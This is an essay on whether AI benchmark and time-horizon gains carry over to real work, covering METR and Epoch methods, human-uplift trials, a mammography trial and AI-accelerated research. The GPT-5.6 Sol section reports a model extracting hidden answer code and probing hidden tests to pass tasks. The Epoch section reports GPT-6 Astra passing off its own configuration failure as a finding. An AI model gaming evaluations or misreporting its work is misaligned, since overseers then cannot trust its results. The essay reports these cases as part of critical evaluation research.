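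It is much harder to say how far a gain on one type of question extends to the ability the benchmark is named after. Gains on text questions with short, checkable answers are broad enough that most are likely to be real. The evidence for images is mixed, and some chest X-ray scores are nearly worthless. For work that has no short, checkable answer, a benchmark score is weak evidence either way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Epoch's actual tasks to the two models that lead its index of benchmark results, and both fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

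## What the capability trend lines measure

A benchmark with a maximum score of 100% can no longer distinguish the best models once they all score close to it. To track progress for longer, researchers use measures with no upper limit. The best known is the *time horizon*, which the research group METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

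Both investors and campaigners who want to slow AI development cite METR's chart. Each point on either line is an estimate from a statistical model, not a direct observation like those in a temperature record. Some of these estimates are much more certain than others.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (so one hour and four hours average to two). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals know little about the project beforehand. A "two-hour task" is therefore roughly what a new employee could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the code might be much quicker.

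An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

The left side is the *log-odds* of success, which is zero when p is 50%. On the right, a reflects the agent's ability, and b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. METR sets both numbers by fitting the curve to the agent's results. At 50% the right side must also be zero, which gives

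50% time horizon = 2^(a/b) minutes

Suppose a = 4.74 and b = 0.6. Then a/b is 7.9, and the 50% horizon is 2^7.9, about 240 minutes, or four hours. For an 80% chance, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((4.74 − 1.39)/0.6), about 48 minutes. For 99%, the horizon is little more than one minute. METR does not report horizons at that level because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

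The four hours in a four-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents typically finish several times faster. An agent succeeds about half the time on average at tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time predicts average success fairly well, but it leaves out much of what makes a particular task difficult for an AI.

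### The trend from March 2025 to November 2026

METR's original chart showed the best models' horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the larger set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on longer tasks. At seven months per doubling, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, and at 3.6 months it grows about tenfold.

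Some of the change between the first two versions came from the tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the old tasks also showed a speed-up, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so the acceleration is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

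For any single task, tenfold growth is a smaller improvement than it sounds. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, and with b = 0.6 each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds, for a total of about 2. That raises a 50% chance of success to 88%. An exponential rise in minutes is therefore equivalent to a steady rise in *a*.

### Did the 2025 extrapolation succeed?

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best horizon to about 3.3 hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is above the extrapolation. Growth continued without leveling off, as the trend line predicted, but it was faster than predicted.

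According to the early-2026 blog post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original 2025 report also noted that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though this rested on only six models. That rate would have given between 5 and 16 hours by February 2026. The result fell inside this range, but a range that wide was fairly hard to miss. A reader commented on the post that Opus 4.6 did not stand out on the chart of 80% horizons. Its 50% estimate may therefore have been partly luck.

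People who used their own judgment to adjust the trend erred in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible. That August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) conceded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's figure for November 2026 does not show a slowdown yet.

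The continued exponential growth fits the definition of a novel prediction, because nobody used the models of 2026 to draw the line of 2025. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in calculating a horizon, so the method does not build the growth in. But a prediction supports a theory only if the theory implies it. Newton's laws implied when Halley's comet would return, whereas no theory of machine learning implied a doubling time of seven months, or of three and a half. The extrapolation is evidence that horizons grow exponentially, but it gives very little evidence about why they do, and therefore about when they might stop.

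### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In METR's formula, each doubling of the human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's own results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and the same for every system. A flexible curve will always fit better than a straight line, so they fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the rest. It predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy they had chosen.

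The curve is close to straight for most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

The correction mainly affects the history of the trend, because the estimates change most for models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and hardly at all for the strongest models. Still, the longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond that.

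Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their own model's ability numbers, the equivalent of a in the formula, and rescaled them to minutes. These matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its unit, minutes of human work, is misleading. This is fairly reassuring about the direction of the line, but less so about the specific durations on the vertical axis.

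### Errors in the human times

METR has no valid measurement of how long people take on 29% of the tasks, often because too few succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for tasks about as long as those the leading models can now complete. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on November 29, calculates how much such errors could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a task's recorded length is based only on the people who finished it. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor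 of 2.3.

The two findings are consistent because an error that halves every recorded task time also halves every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error whose relative size varies with task length can change the doubling time. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, so that a task recorded as eight hours would take a typical engineer sixteen, while the one-hour tasks were timed correctly. A recorded rise from one hour to eight is three doublings, which take 10.8 months at 3.6 months each. The true rise, from one hour to sixteen, would be four doublings in the same period, or one every 2.7 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR has not published the necessary data.

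### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of long tasks

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. By Cotra's count, it at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours. When a model fails so few tasks, a handful of results determine where its curve crosses 50%.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, those few results depended on how METR dealt with cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating than by any other public model it had run with the same standard software, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

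| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives too low an estimate if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for getting around the test. The lowest figure is probably the most useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model, since a person who assigns a task wants it done within the rules.

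METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but a point that researchers have checked against the trend cannot serve as independent evidence for the trend.

Longer tasks would help, although Cotra doubts that "time horizon" means much beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but a project that would take one person a year is usually a collection of shorter tasks. METR already excludes the obvious cases by counting a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most long projects divide up almost as easily, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continual progress on a project of any size, and a longer horizon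 would add little. Cotra thinks this is probably not quite true, because dividing the work well may itself take months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It uses *item-response theory*, the branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the version that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

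score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If s is 0.1, for example, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model 10 points above that difficulty 73%, and one 20 points above it 88%. This is the same curve as METR's, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of a task's length.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new one a week later. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points is about four months of progress at that rate. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and a model at 174 is not 3% more capable than one at 169.

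Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's measure covers one kind of work in a unit anyone can understand, while Epoch's covers many kinds in a unit that has no meaning outside the index. Epoch's unit has this limitation because the index combines so many tests. Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons for models that METR cannot measure. However, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the resulting 80% horizons are 33 and 41 times longer than those from internal work at OpenAI and Google.

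Progress on the index may also be accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Outsiders cannot properly check the explanation for the faster gains, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

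### Are growing sets of benchmarks like epicycles?

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested whether this is becoming less true, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. It used a standard method to find the weighted sum of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. Psychologists call the equivalent for human test scores *g*, for general intelligence. On four benchmarks, the weighted sum explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length appeared.

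Krakauer calls the development of language models a "Ptolemaic Succession". In the ideal history of science, simple mechanisms replace complicated models, whereas language models have become more capable as their designs have become more complicated. He applies the phrase to the models, but it could also describe the tests. He thinks each generation of models brings out differences that the old benchmarks can't detect, so researchers have to add new ones. A critic could say they are adding tests to preserve the idea of general ability, as astronomers supposedly added circles to preserve the Earth-centered system.

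The evidence for a decline in the general factor is weak. The figure of 64% comes from four models, and Krakauer warns that such a small sample cannot confirm a second factor. When he pooled the models and added them in order of release, the first factor explained more than 90% of the variance throughout. The newest models also score near the top of several old benchmarks, where small differences are mostly noise. This noise lowers the correlations even if the models have not specialized.

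Another of Krakauer's results follows largely from arithmetic. After removing the general factor from five benchmarks, he found that the leftover scores were mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24, and read this as specialization that the general factor had hidden. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that factor, so removing it makes each model's five leftover scores add up to nearly zero. Their average correlation must then be close to −1/4, whatever the models are like. The exceptions are more informative. Two tests of difficult reasoning remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and short programming problems. However, the correlation between the reasoning tests fell from 0.92 to 0.13 from one period to the next, with only seven or eight models in each.

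The comparison between new benchmarks and epicycles has two weaknesses. First, Gingerich showed that astronomers did not keep adding epicycles. Second, an epicycle adds adjustable parameters that help a theory fit existing observations. A new benchmark is closer to Tycho's measurements of Mars, because it adds observations, any of which may contradict the theory.

Epoch's index has one adjustable parameter for each model and two for each benchmark, its difficulty and slope. With 100 models and 40 benchmarks, it would have 180 parameters to fit up to 4,000 scores, so it could not match every possible set of scores. The main risk comes from the slope. If a new test ranks the models very differently from the others, the best fit gives it a low slope, so it has little influence on any model's capability number. The index could therefore keep rising smoothly while barely reflecting a test of some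 separate ability. It helps to check tests of a particular ability as well when that ability is the one of interest.

### What each gain costs

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, users paid about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than eighteen months later, they paid 0.04 cents. The average rate implies only a roughly 47-fold drop over eighteen months, so the price fell unusually fast in this example, by a factor of 750.

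Total spending, by contrast, has risen. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion for 2025. The four companies planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, going by the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Much of this money pays for computers that serve existing users, so neither total measures the cost of improving models.

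The price of a fixed benchmark score, unlike the size of budgets, measures what it costs to have last year's abilities this year. For XCON, that cost rose with every rule added. For language models it falls by more than 90% a year, so old abilities do not take resources away from new ones in the same way. However, small, cheap models may have learned to do well on a benchmark without matching larger models on other tasks, in which case the price of the score has fallen further than the price of the ability.

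The computing power needed for the next gain is the better test of how far a method can go, and here the evidence is less favorable. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that computing power for AI grew three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons grew at about the same rate until 2024. Each doubling of the horizon therefore took about twice the computing power of the one before. Since then, according to the post, horizons have grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, without any faster growth in computing costs. If computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, each doubling at that pace takes about 45% more computing power than the last.

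Each gain still takes more resources than the one before, but the increase has become smaller. The post suggests that the improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Reinforcement learning used only a small share of the computing budget at first, and its use cannot keep growing so quickly once that share is large. The post also estimates that continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Funding could therefore run out well before anyone finds out whether the method can reach its goal.

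Measuring the models involves upkeep that more closely resembles maintaining rules. Between March 2025 and January 2026, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could cheat. These changes affected 40% of the set in ten months, which is close to the turnover of XCON's rules. Timing people on the tasks is also becoming more expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt a task, so a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of skilled work, or ten weeks for one full-time engineer, even if everyone succeeded.

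## Do the gains carry over to real work?

Researchers can test AI models much as testers in the 1960s tried out machine translations on readers. They give a model someone's actual work and measure whether that person gets a usable result.

### Epoch's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the results by hand, using the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

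In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November Hong tested newer models, including the successors of both. Setting the work scores beside Epoch's index shows whether gains on benchmarks came with gains at work:

| Model | Tested | Epoch index | Work score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
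| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

Anthropic's model improved on both measures, while OpenAI's rose about 5 points on the index but did no better at Epoch's work. The comparison assumes that Epoch kept the tasks and requirements nearly the same between rounds. It is also rather noisy, because there are only 11 tasks and failing one completely would lower a model's score by nine points. Still, a 17-point difference between two models that tie on the index is hard to reconcile with the idea that the index measures readiness for this kind of work.

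None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. This result understates what the models can do. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the testers keep dropping tasks that models have mastered, the remaining tasks will always seem too hard for models.

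A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements first, so it may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. The model then presented these failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing. In the later round, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check itself would not have helped much.

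Partial success can turn into full success suddenly, though. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 80% of the time, it meets all ten only 11% of the time. At 95% each, it meets all ten 60% of the time.

### Other collections of work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 finished, paid freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The most common faults were poor quality and incomplete work. This is a useful baseline, but it is poor evidence about the models of December 2026 because the agents tested are now more than a year old.

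The choice of work also affects which model looks best. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, although it did badly at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the most advanced models to matter less. Because of that selection, the ranking isn't evidence of how far AI's abilities extend across the economy, though it may well be right for a chip designer.

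### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update included work without an answer key. One task was to design a new test of AI models, which METR's researchers then scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It also says METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which is hard to reconcile with a rating above the bar. METR's own rating is the safer guide, and it implies real improvement from a low start.

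In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Each result depends on expert graders, who are slow and may disagree.

OpenAI has reported a similar gap internally, with its models doing worse on tasks that employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam tries to express the gap in hours by converting index scores into time horizons, and gets 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, at an 80% chance of success. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work, which would be about 12 minutes.

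The size of this ratio should not be taken too literally, partly because some real requests are impossible, an objection that Naam also discusses. If nobody could complete a share u of the tasks as assigned, then an agent that succeeds on 80% of all tasks must succeed on a larger share of the possible ones:

required success on possible tasks = 0.8 / (1 − u)

If 10% of requests are impossible (u = 10%), the agent must complete 89% of the rest. On a METR-style curve with the slope used earlier (b = 0.6), this cuts the measured horizon by a factor of 2.2. If u is 19%, the agent must complete nearly 99% of the rest, and the horizon falls by a factor of about 32. So a difference of a few percentage points in u could determine whether impossible requests explain much of the gap or little of it. The gap probably also reflects a real weakness in the models, since they fell short on Epoch's tasks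 even though Epoch's staff could do all of them.

### Trials with software developers

None of these tests measures what happens when a person works with a model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) describes the best-known randomized trial of this, run by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools.

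The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The programmers were working on code they knew very well, with the models of early 2025, so the result doesn't apply to all programmers or to current models. The more lasting lesson may be that they misjudged whether AI had helped, even though they had just done the work.

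METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. For programmers who returned from the first trial, jobs took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, and the interval again included no effect. Some programmers would not join a study that might forbid them to use AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would presumably have helped most on those jobs, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit.

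A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

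This is a much better sign than a higher benchmark score, because a person was doing the work and reached the same result sooner with the newer model. But the pilot covered only one task, with a result that can be timed. It also compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working alone.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The largest trial was in medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial in which about 106,000 women received either this standard reading or one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

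Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. ecancer (January 2026) reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in the number of readings radiologists had to do.

Finding more cancers is only a proxy for the goal, which is to prevent deaths and serious illness. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include tumors that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. Finding harmless tumors would not reduce the number of interval cancers, so their rate is a better proxy. There were 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it, a reduction of 12%. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is a difference of about eleven women,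 which chance could explain.

The trial is good evidence that AI can save radiologists a lot of work without making screening worse. It is weaker evidence that AI makes women healthier, and it did not measure deaths. It is still far stronger evidence than the chest X-ray scores that a model could earn without seeing the image. The AI in the Swedish trial had to find tumors in women whose diagnoses nobody yet knew, and a radiologist still read every mammogram.

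### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Gains could matter most in AI research itself, since models that improve it could help produce better models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. METR based the estimate on over eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models.

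The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate includes internal models that the public has never used, and Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

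METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it. Anthropic had passages removed, including METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the removed information could help other developers. METR also writes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

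### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through more computing power for training and through better algorithms:

total growth = growth from computing power + growth from better algorithms

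Suppose computing power and better algorithms each add 0.5 units a year. To double the total to 2 units while computing power still adds 0.5, better algorithms have to add 1.5, three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a standard economic model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power for experiments, doubling the rate takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times, but calls it very uncertain.

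Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, and Cotra finds the agreement striking. The agreement shouldn't carry much weight, because the programmers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report in February 2026, and METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the wording. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

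If Cotra's assumptions are right, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, because the rest of the process has not sped up. The gains would then transfer weakly however good the AI's work is. For example, a company that uses AI to write its code ten times faster may get its products to customers only slightly sooner.

METR's twofold estimate is also limited because it measures progress with a benchmark index rather than tests on real work. It shows that Anthropic, with AI's help, is raising its scores faster on tasks that have clear answers. The company's models may not be improving twice as fast at everything else, and GPT-6.2 Astra's unchanged work score is a reason for caution.

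The number matters because, according to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

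### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Much of a researcher's value lies in deciding what to try next. Two tests of this ability, with confusingly similar names, gave opposite results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models and 24 recruited human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran them for everyone, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

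Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, while the paper's estimate for a human was 77%. When Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

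With only 92 pairs, scores from random guessing typically vary by about 5 points. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer results don't prove that models have become worse. But the shortfall from 77% is too large to be due to chance, and there is no sign of the rapid improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn found.

In *TasteVal*, the model gets the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it can recover from a bad choice, while in *TASTE* it has to judge a proposal before anyone has carried it out. The correct answer in *TASTE* is also whatever experts preferred. Experts can be wrong about which research will succeed, so an answer that differs from theirs might occasionally be right. But nobody has yet followed up the proposals to see which ones worked, so there is no evidence that expert error explains the models' poor scores.

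### Does checkability explain the difference?

AI has done best at real work where someone can easily check the result. Epoch AI found that models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment, and in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI has solved famous open problems. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning requires each of a model's attempts to be graded, and a computer can grade a program or a sum but not a research proposal. Epoch also found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

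The Swedish trial complicates this explanation. Nobody can tell immediately whether a mammogram was read correctly, and a missed tumor may go undetected for two years. But hospitals have many old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they know, so developers could still train and test a program on correct answers. Slow checking may be good enough if there are plenty of past cases with known outcomes. Research proposals don't provide enough of these cases, because most are never carried out.

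Some failures also occurred where checking was easy. GPT-6 Astra could have detected that its own setting had caused 22% of its runs to return nothing. The programmers in METR's first trial could run automatic tests on their code, yet AI slowed them down. Tests check that code works, but the owners of a long-lived project also want code that is easy to read and fits the rest of the project, and the programmers had to spend time reviewing and correcting what the AI wrote.

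Hard-to-check work tends to be difficult for other reasons too, since it often takes longer, involves images or layout, and depends on knowledge that an organization has never written down. None of these studies varied only how easy the work was to check. METR's fixed-task method could probably be adapted to do so by giving everyone the same job but giving only some of them a program that scores their work.

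Until someone runs that experiment, checkability is the best guide to where gains will carry over, but it is not a proven cause. A hospital or software company can reasonably expect benchmark gains to help with well-defined jobs whose results its staff still check, and it can confirm this with its own trial. As with XCON, such help would be progress toward useful work, even if the system remained poor at choosing which research to pursue.

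## New results in mathematics and cryptography

Mathematics has many unsolved problems whose solutions a computer could check almost at once. One is to find a 668-row *Hadamard matrix*, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI included the problem in a collection of such problems. The search could take years, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a proposed grid in a moment.

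An open problem of this kind directly tests whether a model has produced new knowledge, much as an assay tested gold. The model can't have memorized an answer that nobody had, whereas the answers to benchmarks such as FrontierMath are already known to the people who write them and could leak. Success also doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

The main risk is that a problem that appears open has already been solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left a huge number of problems, some so obscure that a solution can go unnoticed. Scientific American describes how language models can find proofs in papers unknown even to experts, and some early AI "solutions" were existing proofs found this way. An overlooked proof is much less likely for a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

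### The Jacobian conjecture

Suppose a rule turns three numbers into three new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The rule's *Jacobian determinant* is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks a tiny volume around a point. If this factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule never sends two neighboring points to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture claimed that the rule then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, so one can always run it backward. With one number instead of three, this is easy to prove, because a curve with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line.

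On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Writing u for 1 + xy, the rule turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2 and u is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0.

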